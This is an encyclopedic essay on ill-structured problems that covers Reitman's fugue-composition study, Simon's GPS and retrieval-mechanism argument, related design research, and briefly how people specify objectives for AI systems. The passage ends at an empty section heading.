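# Ill-structured problems: Reitman and Simon on problems without clear goals

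## What makes a problem well structured

An ill-structured problem lacks a definite goal, set of states or set of permitted steps when work on it begins. In a puzzle where six travellers must cross a river in a two-person boat, the goal and the allowed crossings are clear from the start. Designing a house is ill structured because nobody can say beforehand what would count as the right house, or list every material and shape that might occur to the architect along the way.

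Walter Reitman, an American psychologist, gave the first extensive account of ill-structured problems in the 1960s, partly by studying a composer at work on a fugue. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, took up the subject after him. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon argued that no real boundary separates these problems from well-structured ones. He also complained that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", defined by what it is not. Understanding the term therefore requires knowing what a well-structured problem is, and the early writers did not quite agree on that.

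### A test for the answer

The oldest of the definitions asks for one thing only, a way to check an answer. John McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, a paper of 1956, called an intellectual problem well defined if there is a test that one can apply to a proposed solution. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given a wrong one, it may either reject it or run on for ever. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such test, and this let McCarthy put every well-defined problem into the same form. Let f_m be the function that machine number m computes, and let r be the output that the solver wants. To solve the problem is to find a number g(m, r) such that

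f_m(g(m, r)) = r

If the machine squares whatever number it receives, and r is 1,369, the answer is 37.

A machine can always find such an answer if there is one. It tries the whole numbers in turn, running each trial for a limited number of steps and returning later with a higher limit, so that a computation that never ends cannot block the others. If no answer exists, the machine may run forever, because no general procedure can detect that case. McCarthy knew this method was slow, and likened it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay.

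In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky described a well-defined problem, without reference to Turing machines, as one that comes with some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Minsky remarked that all such problems are trivial in one sense, since a blind search through the possibilities will eventually find any solution that exists. But a full search of checkers involves some 10^40 choices of move, and one of chess some 10^120. Minsky reckoned that even a computer built from every particle in the galaxy could not complete the chess search. A solver can therefore have a test for solutions and still be unable to find one that passes.

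McCarthy and Minsky also recognized problems that their definitions excluded. McCarthy ended by remarking that not every worthwhile problem is well defined. His example was a problem whose answers are more or less satisfactory, where nobody can tell in reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Minsky imagined a device that can only pick the better of two attempts. The device defines no goal, but if its rankings are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, it at least defines progress, and a machine can do the best it can within a time limit. An architect choosing between two sketches is in roughly this position.

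Simon and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell defined well-structured problems differently in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published version of a banquet address to operations researchers in November 1957. They called a problem well structured if it could be described with numerical variables, its goal was a definite objective function (such as a profit to maximise or a cost to minimise), and a known routine could compute the solution in actual numbers. They called every other problem ill structured.

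The third condition matters most because it requires a method, whereas McCarthy and Minsky required only a test. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets McCarthy's definition because a machine can check a proof, but the problem isn't numerical, and in 1958 no practical algorithm existed for finding proofs. In a 1969 chapter, *Heuristic Programming* (reprinted in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics*, 1980), Newell recalled that by the 1958 standard, the first programs that proved theorems and played checkers already counted as successes with ill-structured problems. Reitman thought this standard far too generous, because those programs' goals and starting data had been specified so exactly.

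### The General Problem Solver and the river crossing

Simon's later list of criteria stays close to what one program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), needed. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw built GPS, whose first version dates from 1957. It could claim to be general because its core referred only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract, while a separate "task environment" supplied the facts about one kind of problem. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes this division in detail. The GPS-2-2 version had two task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle.

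In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross from the left bank of a river to the right. The boat holds one or two people and cannot cross empty. Cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber in the same place. Saul Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, showed that three facts describe any position between crossings: the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. The start is (3, 3, left) and the goal is (0, 0, right). Amarel's first description named each traveller separately, which gives 128 arrangements of six people and a boat. Recording only the number of each group on the left bank and the boat's side reduces these to 32, and in 20 of them no one is eaten.

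Simon listed five things that GPS requires before it can start. For the puzzle they might look like this:

1. A description of the goal, or a test for it: (0, 0, right).
2. Terms for describing the start, the goal and everything between: the triples.
3. Operators, with the conditions for using them: five possible boatloads in either direction, each allowed only if nobody ends up as dinner.
4. Differences between states, and tests to detect them: people remain on the left bank; the boat is on the right while people still wait on the left.
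5. A table connecting each difference to operators that reduce it: for waiting people, send two across; for a boat on the wrong side, bring it back with as few people as possible.

GPS uses all this in means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, finds an operator relevant to that difference in the table, and tries to apply it. If the operator's conditions are not met, GPS makes meeting them a new, smaller problem and works on it the same way.

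At (3, 3, left) the difference is six waiting people, so the table suggests a boatload of two. Two missionaries can't go, because they would leave one missionary with three cannibals. Two cannibals can go, which gives (3, 1, right). The boat is now on the wrong side, so one cannibal rows it back. One of the four shortest solutions in Amarel's search continues as follows.

| Crossing | In the boat | State afterwards | People on the left |
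|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cannibals | (3, 1, right) | 4 |
| 2 | 1 cannibal | (3, 2, left) | 5 |
| 3 | 2 cannibals | (3, 0, right) | 3 |
| 4 | 1 cannibal | (3, 1, left) | 4 |
| 5 | 2 missionaries | (1, 1, right) | 2 |
| 6 | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | (2, 2, left) | 4 |
| 7 | 2 missionaries | (0, 2, right) | 2 |
| 8 | 1 cannibal | (0, 3, left) | 3 |
| 9 | 2 cannibals | (0, 1, right) | 1 |
| 10 | 1 cannibal | (0, 2, left) | 2 |
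| 11 | 2 cannibals | (0, 0, right) | 0 |

The table of differences works well for the first five crossings. At the sixth, following it would mean sending one person back, which is fatal either way. If a missionary returns alone, one missionary is left with two cannibals on the right, and if a cannibal returns alone, the same happens on the left. Two people have to return, which doubles the number waiting, and this is the only legal move that does not undo the previous one. Amarel called it a stumbling block for people, who tend to pass over moves that look bad by a crude measure of progress. A computer can find it without any guidance by running through the roughly fifteen positions it reaches. A solver can therefore use how much a move reduces differences to decide what to try first, but cannot require every move to reduce them.

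### Simon's six criteria

Simon did not think anyone could define "well structured" formally. What he offered was a list of requirements that people had proposed at one time or another, and he called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them. In plainer words than his:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space, meaning a set of states that the solver can represent and the steps between them, has room for the start, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
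3. The space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and those that the solver might merely consider.
4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the space reflects with complete accuracy the laws of nature that decide what each action does.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can get at the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

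The first criterion restates McCarthy's and Minsky's test. Simon says that the first three criteria correspond closely to GPS's goal test, descriptive terms and operators, and that the fourth corresponds to its differences and table of connections together.

That last match looks the loosest. A table of connections records only which operator helps with which difference, and a solver can learn other things. For example, the boatloads in the table above are the same from bottom to top as from top to bottom. Amarel noticed this symmetry, proved that it holds for the puzzle in general, and used it to search from both ends at once, so that finding half the route is enough. Neither a triple nor an entry in a table of differences can express the symmetry. Some other problem space might, which is presumably why Simon wrote "one or more". Still, if even a children's puzzle needs a second space to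 represent something worth knowing about it, the fourth criterion is demanding.

Simon set the fifth criterion aside for GPS because the program works on a formal statement of the problem and does not act on the physical world. With a real boat, the criterion would apply, and the description would have to predict the current, any leaks and the cannibals' behavior.

The sixth criterion covers only the basic processes, such as applying one operator or running one test. It doesn't guarantee that the solver will finish in reasonable time. Simon pointed out that many problems in proper form for GPS have no solution, and that others would take too many steps to solve in practice. He added that what counts as practicable depends on the computing power "(and patience)" of the solver. A problem can therefore become better structured when the solver gets a faster computer.

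### Newell's alternative: weak methods

Newell's 1969 chapter takes this dependence on the solver further by starting from the solver's methods. For Newell, a method consists of a problem statement, which specifies what the solver must know to use the method, and a procedure that uses that knowledge. A method is general if its statement fits many problems, and powerful if its procedure usually finds a good solution using few resources. Adding a condition to the statement gives the procedure more information to use but reduces the number of problems the method fits, so more general methods tend to be less powerful.

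The simplex method, a standard algorithm for allocating resources, requires non-negative numerical quantities, linear constraints on them and a linear sum to maximise. When a problem meets these conditions, the method guarantees the best answer. Generate-and-test applies much more widely because it requires only a way to produce candidates and a way to check them. It will eventually open any combination lock, but trying the combinations can take so long that safes are still useful.

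Newell called such undemanding methods weak, and identified four more in the programs of the day: matching an expression against a template, hill climbing, heuristic search and induction. Means-ends analysis is a variant of heuristic search that selects an operator based on the difference between the current state and the desired one. Heuristic search stores the positions it has reached and can resume from any of them, whereas hill climbing keeps only the best so far. A hill climber that measured progress by the number of people on the left bank would get stuck after one crossing, because bringing the boat back would make that number worse.

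From this, Newell hypothesized that a solver finds a problem ill structured when the power of the methods it can apply falls below some threshold. His example is a firm that must decide where to put a new warehouse. The problem looks well structured if the firm has bought or developed a reliable procedure for siting warehouses, but ill structured if the firm has only general reasoning to rely on. The river crossing is also well structured under this hypothesis, even for a solver with only weak methods, because it has so few positions to search that those methods are powerful enough.

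Newell conceded that he had no uniform measure of power, and so no exact threshold, but replied that the idea of an ill-structured problem is just as vague. Earl Sacerdoti, in *Automatic Problem Solving*, later judged weak methods insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity. That fits Newell's account, since he never claimed they had much power, but it is discouraging if solvers have nothing else for ill-structured problems.

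Defining structure by the strength of the available methods also has a drawback. It puts a theorem that nobody knows how to prove in the same class as a house that nobody has yet imagined, although a machine could check a proof of the theorem and no such check exists for the house.

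## Reitman's ill-defined problems and the composition of a fugue

A fugue is a piece of music for several melodic lines, called voices. One voice begins with a short theme, and the others take it up in turn while the earlier voices continue with music that fits against it. Composers have written fugues since at least the seventeenth century, and teachers have long used them to train and examine composition students.

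Reitman made the fugue his main example of what he called an ill-defined problem. Around 1960 he was at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, in the same research group as Newell and Simon. He worked on the fugue with Marta Sánchez, a Chilean pianist who taught eurythmics (a way of learning music through bodily movement) there. They supervised a detailed record of a composer at work, which became one of the group's working papers in November 1960. A copy is among Simon's papers, and Bell (2020) describes its contents in *On fugues and functionalism*.

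### One composer at the piano

The composer, probably called Cliff, said aloud what he was thinking as he worked at a piano, and the experimenter used the transcript, known as a thinking-aloud protocol, as evidence about the steps he took. Newell and Simon had already used this method with college students while developing GPS. The experimenter may have been Sánchez, Reitman or someone called Nelson, and Bell thinks more than one person probably took the role.

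There were at least five sessions, with a gap of a month or more at one point. The transcript runs to about 150 pages and mixes speech with musical notation, showing the options the composer tried at the keyboard. The finished fugue is in an appendix. It is atonal, meaning it isn't in any key. In a traditional fugue, the second voice usually enters in a related key, and the rules of harmony limit which notes can sound together. A composer who gives up keys loses much of that guidance, so the instruction to write a fugue leaves even more choices open than usual.

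### Open constraints

Reitman used "constraint" for anything that helps to define a problem. An open constraint is only partly specified when work begins. In a passage of his 1965 textbook *Cognition and Thought* that Simon quotes, Reitman wrote that composing a fugue starts with one main constraint, "that the end product be a fugue", and that even this one is open. The other constraints are "generated from one transformation of the problem to the next", a process Reitman called constraint proliferation.

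The tenth page of the transcript has an example. The composer has a theme and is looking for a counter-melody, a second line that fits the theme but still sounds like a melody in its own right. He tries an idea he calls "enlarged syncopation" (syncopation puts the accents off the main beat), and drops it at once because "it's repetitive of the theme itself". The same line might have been fine against a different theme. The composer had created this test for the counter-melody when he chose his theme, so nobody could have written it down before he started.

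In the river-crossing puzzle, too, earlier moves affect later ones, because the legal boatloads depend on who is already on each bank. But the rule about cannibals is complete from the start, and a machine can apply it to any position. The composer's rule was more like "the counter-melody must be different enough from the theme", and he had to judge for himself how different was enough.

Another requirement applied from the start, although the task did not mention it. The composer spoke several times of writing "pianistically", and Reitman concluded that suiting the music to the instrument was a further kind of constraint. A passage that is comfortable to play on the piano can be awkward on the violin, and vice versa. This requirement came from the composer's background as a pianist rather than from an earlier decision about the piece, as the test for the counter-melody had, and it became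 visible only when he had particular notes to judge.

Other composers also care about the instrument they are writing for. In *Problem-Solving Strategies in Music Composition*, McAdams followed a contemporary work from its conception to its premiere. The composer had to write each of five themes for both solo piano and a chamber orchestra of sixteen, and what the piano and the orchestra could play was important to how he solved the problem.

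### Where the information is missing

Reitman (1964), in *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems*, proposed to sort problems by how much information each part of the problem supplies. That is the summary given by the cognitive scientist Vinod Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, who illustrates the idea with a puzzle in which letters stand for digits:

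DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

The solver of a cryptarithmetic puzzle knows the starting position and what a finished answer looks like, and can only replace letters with digits and add. For someone writing a novel, the start is incompletely specified, the goal is specified even less, and the steps are not specified at all. Writing a fugue is similar, although "fugue" narrows the goal more than "novel" does.

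Bell reports that Reitman placed fugue composition at the most ill-defined end of a spectrum. So Reitman, too, thought that problems could be more or less well defined, and the later disagreement with Simon is not about that.

A later definition covers more than open constraints. Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified or underspecified, open-textured, or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. A concept is open-textured when no definition settles every case, which is probably true of "different enough from the theme". Reitman's term does not cover intractability, which is the obstacle in chess.

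### From a fugue to its parts

How does anyone begin with so little to go on? Reitman compared the process to a grammar. A grammar of English can expand "sentence" into "subject plus predicate", and then expand "subject" into smaller parts. In the same way, he suggested, one can think of a fugue as expanding step by step:

- fugue → exposition + development + conclusion
- exposition → thematic material + countermaterial
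- thematic material → motive + development of motive

The exposition is the opening section, where the voices enter with the theme. A motive is a short figure, often just a few notes. Someone who has no idea how to write "a fugue" can probably think of a motive, so the expansion turns a goal that is too vague to work on into smaller, workable ones. GPS also replaces a large goal with smaller ones, so there is no obvious reason it should have failed here.

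But the expansion stops before it reaches individual notes. A grammar of English ends in a dictionary, where "article" can become only "the" or "a", whereas "motive" can become almost any handful of notes. The second rule also lists thematic material and countermaterial as though a composer could choose each independently. The rejected counter-melody satisfied the rule because it was countermaterial, but it failed because of the thematic material the composer had already chosen.

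A solver may have a choice about which of these connections to respect. Goel found that an architect designing a post office divided the job into 34 parts, such as the roof and the flow of traffic, and made only 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, about 7%. A student solving the letter puzzle divided it into its six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. Goel's explanation is that connections in the puzzle are logical, because a digit carried from one column necessarily changes the next, while a designer is largely free to decide which connections matter. The composer probably had similar freedom, and could have decided that he liked the echo and kept the repetitive counter-melody.

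### GPS and Argus

Reitman originally wanted to find out whether GPS could accommodate the writing of a fugue. How people create music is too broad a question to work on directly, so he replaced it with a more concrete one, which he called a surrogate question: how might one reproduce and explain a particular composer's behavior, using GPS as the model of his thinking? In a passage that Bell quotes from the 1965 book, Reitman wrote that the early versions of GPS could not encompass "important aspects of the behavior."

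Constraint proliferation would be a problem for GPS. Before it started writing the counter-melody, the program would need a difference such as "too much like the theme", a way to detect it and an operator to reduce it. A programmer who had read the transcript could supply all three, but would then have done what the composer did for himself, which was to notice that resemblance to the theme mattered at all. The next decision might call for another test that wasn't in the table.

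According to Bell, Reitman's heaviest criticism was that GPS worked strictly serially, dealing with one thing at a time in an order determined by its goals. Reitman wanted a model in which a thought about one thing could occur in the middle of work on another.

He described such a model, Argus, in a 1964 article with Richard Grove and Richard Shoup. Argus stored concepts in a network and passed "activation" values between them, so that several elements could change at once. Reitman acknowledged two inspirations for this: the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of nerve cells act together as units, and Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a design for recognizing patterns in which many simple detectors work in parallel and the strongest response wins. The program shared its name with the many-eyed giant of Greek myth. According to Bell (2021), in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*,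 its distinctive ability was to work on problems out of sequence.

Reitman built interruption into the basic structure of his program, Argus. Work on one problem could give way to "interesting and unexpected ideas about other matters", as when a composer who is stuck on a counter-melody sees how the piece might end. This gave Argus less control than GPS over what it remembered and forgot, and made it more prone to conflict. These traits suited Reitman's aim of modeling human thought, since people forget things and get distracted, though an engineer would normally count them as faults.

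Argus could not compose music, and in 1965 Reitman still expected a program that could write fugues to be some years off. He maintained that the surrogate question was just as powerful despite this, and in one sense he was right, because trying to answer it had shown him where GPS fell short.

### How good is the evidence?

The study followed one composer writing one piece. That is enough to show that constraints can arise during the work, but not how often they arise or whether other composers would discover them in the same way. Goel's study, with twelve protocols from expert designers and four from puzzle solvers, gives some support from outside music. The designers decided for themselves how to evaluate their work and when to stop, based on personal preference, professional practice and what they thought the client expected. In the letter puzzle, the stopping rule was part of the problem.

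Goel also split the transcripts into statements of about fifteen words and recorded where the knowledge in each came from, such as the written brief, the experimenter or the designer's own memory. Coding the fugue transcript in the same way would give a rough estimate of how many constraints came from the task and how many from the composer, which cannot be done by picking out striking episodes such as the failed counter-melody.

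The composer also complained that it was "hard to work with someone around" and to have to speak instead of thinking freely. Goel's designers mostly talked without much difficulty, but Goel had asked them just to voice whatever passed through their minds and warned them against trying to explain what they were doing. The fugue sessions included some longer discussions between composer and experimenter, which could easily encourage explanation. Perhaps the composer rejected the counter-melody because it resembled the theme, or perhaps he simply disliked the sound and then found a reason to give the experimenter.

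Bell points out that recording and transcription also removed the composer's gestures, which Sánchez, with her training in movement, would almost certainly have noticed. This matters most for the requirement to write pianistically. If the composer's hand hesitated over an awkward stretch, the transcript shows this only if the composer mentioned it. McAdams used notebooks, sketches and interviews, which don't require a composer to talk while composing, but they miss whatever the composer neither wrote down nor remembered.

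The evidence for Argus is weaker than the evidence for open constraints. Reitman built ideas from the transcript into the program, so we would expect it to allow interruptions. A real test would have compared Argus's steps in writing a fugue with the composer's, but Argus could not compose. The fugue study may have led Reitman to a better model of thinking, but it could not show that the model was better.

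Reitman's criticism of GPS applied only to the early versions he had worked with, and he judged them by whether they could reproduce what the composer did. A program could fail that test and still write decent fugues in a way no composer would. Reitman also had not shown that GPS couldn't be fixed, and Simon later proposed keeping it and adding a memory that could supply new constraints as the work went on.

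## Simon's argument that the difference is one of degree

Simon's argument that GPS and a suitable memory are enough has three premises:

1. Structure depends on what the solver can compute and look up in practice. By that standard, even theorem proving and chess fall short.
2. People design things such as houses by alternating between solving a small, well-structured problem and remembering something that changes the problem.
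3. Any solver that works one step at a time, and has either a very large memory or a real environment to deal with, will face problems that look ill structured in the same way.

Simon concluded that well-structured and ill-structured problems may differ only in the size of the knowledge base, and that artificial intelligence needs no new kind of mechanism for the ill-structured ones.

### Theorem proving and chess

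Proving a theorem in formal logic looks as well structured as a problem can be. A machine can check the proof, the states are the formulas that the logic's grammar permits, and the legal moves are its rules of inference. But Simon pointed out that people looking for a proof do things that don't fit this description. They work backwards from formulas they have not proved yet, and they borrow the plan of an earlier proof because the two theorems look alike. For a theorem about "and", "or" and "not", they may draw up a truth table, which is neither a formula nor a rule of inference. The table shows whether a statement holds for every combination of true and false parts.

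Programs of the time could already use some of these resources, including analogies. The difficulty is with the fourth of the six criteria, which requires all the knowledge the solver can acquire to fit into some problem space. If someone has to specify those spaces in advance, a new idea the solver has halfway through makes the problem ill structured. The theorem provers of 1973 usually failed to find a proof among the possible formulas when a theorem was difficult, and people sometimes said the programs needed ingenuity. Simon replied that ingenuity, "whatever it is", generally means breaking the fourth criterion.

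Chess has a best move in every position, at least in principle. Programs usually cannot search far enough to find it, so they maximise an evaluation function, a score for how good a position looks. A program can solve this substitute problem exactly and still lose the game. It cannot take back a move, and the opponent may reply in a way the search did not predict, which leaves the program with a different problem. Simon therefore called chess well structured "in the small", while the program is considering one move, and ill structured "in the large", over the whole game.

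He concluded from these examples, admitting a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. An obvious objection is that the real problem solving must then happen during the formalising, before a program like GPS starts. He and Newell had answered this the year before by arguing that, if it were true, only the first in a series of similar puzzles would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the formal version for the rest. Their answer shows that searching takes effort too, but not that a machine can do the formalising.

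Chess and house design lack structure for different reasons. Everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate, and a program with enough computing power could find the best move. Something close to this has happened in checkers. Reed, in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, recounts that in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that never loses. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, and proving that the program never loses took hundreds of computers nearly two decades. But no amount of computing would let an architect determine what counts as the right house. So Simon showed that chess is less well structured than it looks, but not that it lacks structure in the same way as house design.

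### From "house" to the heating system

Simon's architect starts with very little: the size of the client's family or the number of rooms, and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before taking it seriously. The task then brings to mind other things to settle early on, such as the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. Simon borrowed Reitman's comparison with grammar to show how the job breaks into parts:

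- house → general floor plan + structure
- structure → support + roofing + sheathing + utilities
- utilities → plumbing + heating system + electrical system

When the architect gets to the heating, he finds the requirements in his memory or a handbook. The system should keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, the coldest weather expected, and the sheathing (the layer that covers the frame) loses heat at a known rate. If each square foot loses k units of heat per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside, then A square feet will lose 75kA units per hour on the coldest day, and the heating has to supply at least that much. The architect also recalls the options, which are various fuels and ways of distributing the heat. He now has a small problem with a definite test, although none of this was in the client's instructions.

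A later decision can undo an earlier result. If the architect adds a large window, the house will lose heat faster and the heating may be too weak. Simon acknowledged that a finished design can violate a requirement it met earlier, because the architect has since forgotten it, and that the architect may never think of other requirements. Training helps by teaching architects to divide the work into parts that affect each other as little as possible, and to settle general matters such as style first. An architect who starts with the facade will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms.

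### The retrieval mechanism

Simon drew this process as a diagram with two working parts. One is a problem solver like GPS, which works in the "immediate problem space" of goals, constraints, specifications and sources of options currently in use. The other is a retrieval mechanism, which recognizes familiar features in that space and in any drawings or models, retrieves associated information from long-term memory, and adds it to the space or replaces something already there. It can also interrupt the solver. This partly answers Reitman's complaint about GPS's rigid order of work, because a detail of the heating could now trigger the retrieval of information about the roof.

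The mechanism could consist of productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. In a chess program that Simon sketched, the condition is an arrangement of pieces and the action is to suggest a move worth considering. A composer's memory might hold a similar production that flags any counter-melody with the same rhythm as the theme. If someone had put that production in GPS's memory, GPS would have the test it lacked in Reitman's study.

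Simon argued that even if all the relevant information were gathered at the start, the solver could use only a few pieces of it at a time. It would still have to find the right piece at the right moment, and an observer would still see the problem changing.

Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, leave out this point when they summarise Simon's view. In their version, the solver adds information from background knowledge and outside sources, and can then specify and search the problem space. That would make an ill-structured problem permanently well structured. In Simon's account, the heating problem is well structured while the architect is working on it, but the design of the house as a whole stays ill structured. Saying that he "reduced" ill-structured problems to well-structured ones is equally misleading, since he thought the ill-structured ones came first.

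Simon found the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords specified the speed, armour and other features they wanted, and then one department after another added its own requirements. The expertise of some fourteen departments, each with a fairly well-structured job, served the same purpose as the architect's memory. Conflicts between the departments emerged near the end, and they settled these by compromise at round-table conferences. A robot also gets new information from its surroundings. Its internal picture of the world leaves out most of the detail and its predictions are sometimes wrong, so it has to keep revising the problem, as the architect does when he remembers something.

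All this depends on retrieving the right things. *Creative brains* (2014), a review of research on design, uses the Sydney Opera House as an example. Someone designing an opera house on a harbor might reasonably think of the Vienna opera house and a sailboat, but simply combining the two gives a ludicrous building. The review treats the difficulty of telling relevant features from irrelevant ones as a case of the "frame problem", and acknowledges that its own theory has the same difficulty.

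Simon expected no particular trouble with information from memory, because the programmer decides how to store it, though he conceded that nobody had much experience with such memory stores. A convenient format helps a program find what it is searching for, but the architect's program would also need a way to recognize that the window is relevant to the heating.

### Is the size of the memory the only difference?

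A chess program with thousands of productions would use only a few of them in any one position, so its problem would keep changing during the game, much as the architect's does. Simon generalised this to any solver that works one step at a time and has a memory much larger than what it can use over a short period. Any problem that draws on that memory may look ill structured to such a solver. He therefore suggested that only the size of the knowledge base might distinguish ill-structured problems from well-structured ones.

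The suggestion goes further than the argument. A large memory may be enough to make a problem look ill structured, but some problems look that way even though they require hardly any knowledge. One of Reed's examples is a puzzle made of matches:

III = III + III

The task is to make the equation true by moving one match. The answer is to lay the upright of the plus sign flat, which gives III = III = III. People found this very hard until the experimenters told them that an equation could have two equals signs, and then it became easy. Reed classes the puzzle as ill structured because it is unclear whether the move is legal. People lacked a rule of the game, and knowing much more arithmetic might not have made them sure of it.

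Goel makes a broader case for a difference in kind by comparing designers with puzzle solvers. The detailed results come from five people: the architect with the post office, a mechanical engineer who designed a postal teller machine for it, an instructional designer who planned a package to teach people to use a computer system, and two students working on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, whose transcripts Newell and Simon had published in 1972.

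The students reached 41% of their statements by explicit deduction, compared with 1.3% for the designers. For example, a student might reason that if D is 5, then D + D is 10, so T must be 0 and the next column gets a 1. The designers mostly remembered something and adapted it. They also tried to change the assignment to suit what they knew, whereas the students couldn't change the letters and still be doing the puzzle. The designers kept their early ideas and developed them, while a student who reached a dead end had learned only that this path was wrong.

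Simon could accept much of this. His design relies heavily on memory, so we would expect few deductions in its statements. The renegotiating is more awkward for him because, although his retrieval mechanism can replace one goal with another, nothing in the diagram explains when an architect should argue with the client instead of doing what the client asked.

Goel also conceded that the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and operators, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description. Simon's claim was about the basic mechanisms, and two activities can use the same mechanisms yet look very different overall. The comparison was also between experts, who worked for two to three hours on a job in their own profession, and undergraduates, who worked on a single puzzle. A mathematician working on a long proof would probably also draw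 on memory and hold on to partial results, so some of the differences may come from expertise and the size of the task.

In *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, Goel's collaborator Pirolli (1992) describes a computer simulation that tests the mechanisms more directly. It models one instructional designer who had spent about three hours planning a course to teach ten secretaries to use a text editor. The simulation ran on Soar, a general problem-solving system associated with Newell. When Soar lacks the knowledge to carry out a step directly, it opens a new problem space for that step, so "write a plan for the course" can lead to separate spaces for choosing the content and ordering the lessons.

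The program was meant to produce the same written output as the designer, in the same order, and it did so with about 300 productions. This supports Simon's view that familiar mechanisms can handle design. But the programmers had built the simulation around one person's transcript, and 300 productions fall far short of the very large memory in his argument.

### Two mechanisms or one?

Öllinger and Goel believe that design requires two mechanisms. One works with vague, ambiguous ideas and moves sideways between them, as when an architect turns a rough sketch into a slightly different one. The other works with precise descriptions and adds detail. They doubt that anyone can state the rules behind the sideways moves. If they are right, those moves would be hard to write as operators for GPS.

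Some evidence for a separate mechanism comes from brain injuries. In *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) gave 56 Vietnam War veterans with penetrating brain injuries and 14 healthy people two travel-planning tasks and a tower puzzle, a standard laboratory test of looking ahead. Eighteen veterans with damage at the front of the right prefrontal cortex did worse than the healthy group at planning travel but not at the puzzle. They approached the planning too concretely and had trouble staying at a general level.

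Planning a trip therefore seems to draw on something that a tower puzzle does not, which could be a mechanism for vague ideas. But Simon's retrieval mechanism would also matter more for a trip than for a puzzle, so damage to it might produce the same pattern. The patients' disadvantage was about the same whether or not the planning task involved familiar knowledge. This counts against the retrieval explanation, because a retrieval failure should do the most harm when a task requires the most retrieval. The travel tasks may also simply have been harder, and a second group of patients with the opposite pattern would make a stronger case.

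Reed, who had worked with Simon on river-crossing puzzles in 1975, reviewed four decades of research and agreed with Simon, with qualifications. He found that the concepts psychologists had developed for puzzles also applied to design, but not always with the same effects. In a crossing puzzle with five missionaries and five cannibals, for example, people needed 30 moves on average, but only 20 if the experimenters gave them a subgoal, an intermediate position to aim for. Designers also divide their work into subgoals, but they return to each part repeatedly and build on what they did before. Analogies help with many problems but can hinder design. People who saw sample toys before inventing a new one came up with toys that resembled the samples.

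Reed's review also has a good example of Simon's first premise. Three experienced programmers had to design software to index a book. One retrieved most of the design from memory, another knew enough to work from a plan, and the third had to keep going back to correct deficiencies. They all had the same assignment, so the difference in structure came from what each programmer already knew.

Reed's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Simon's. If designers use subgoals and analogies, the old concepts are useful in design, but designers might also need something else.

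### From a missing memory to the proofs of 2026

Simon reported no working system with the very large store of knowledge he had in mind, and he acknowledged that such a store was absent from existing programs, or at least not prominent in them. He could point to parts of the design working on a small scale. A chess program from the 1950s had separate move generators for goals such as king safety, and each became active when its goal was relevant to the position. A newer program, by John Hayes and Simon, read simple written instructions and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. Simon predicted, but had not shown, that the same mechanisms would still work with a vastly larger memory.

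Theorem proving now offers a partial check on Simon's argument, for problems with a definite test. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. A computer can check a formal version of the proof line by line. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours.

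The theorem provers of 1973 had little stored knowledge and usually failed on difficult theorems. Today's systems have been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics and can prove some of the hardest. That fits Simon's emphasis on knowledge, but these systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in a vast number of numerical weights. Simon had imagined separate items that a retrieval mechanism would pass to a solver like GPS. The networks could be described as a new kind of mechanism or as a new way to build the memory in his diagram. Their proofs do not establish which description is better, or that his own design would have failed with a memory of that size.

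## Stating objectives for AI systems

Objective specification means stating what an AI system is to achieve in a form that the system can act on or that developers can use to train it. With an ill-structured problem, people often have to do this before they know all the criteria. For example, a request for a house doesn't include a test for judging the finished house, so anyone who gives that request to an AI system has to supply one.

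Simon explains how an architect gets his criteria and why he may miss or forget some, but not what makes a criterion the right one. When the navy's departments found that their requirements for a battleship clashed, they chose the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", in the words of the official Simon quotes. Somebody must have had a view of what made a ship valuable, but Simon's diagram doesn't include it. He also remarked that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to supply the constraints. That is fine if the client chose the architect for his taste, but most people don't choose an AI system that way, so they have more reason to ask where its criteria come from.

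### Who judges the result?

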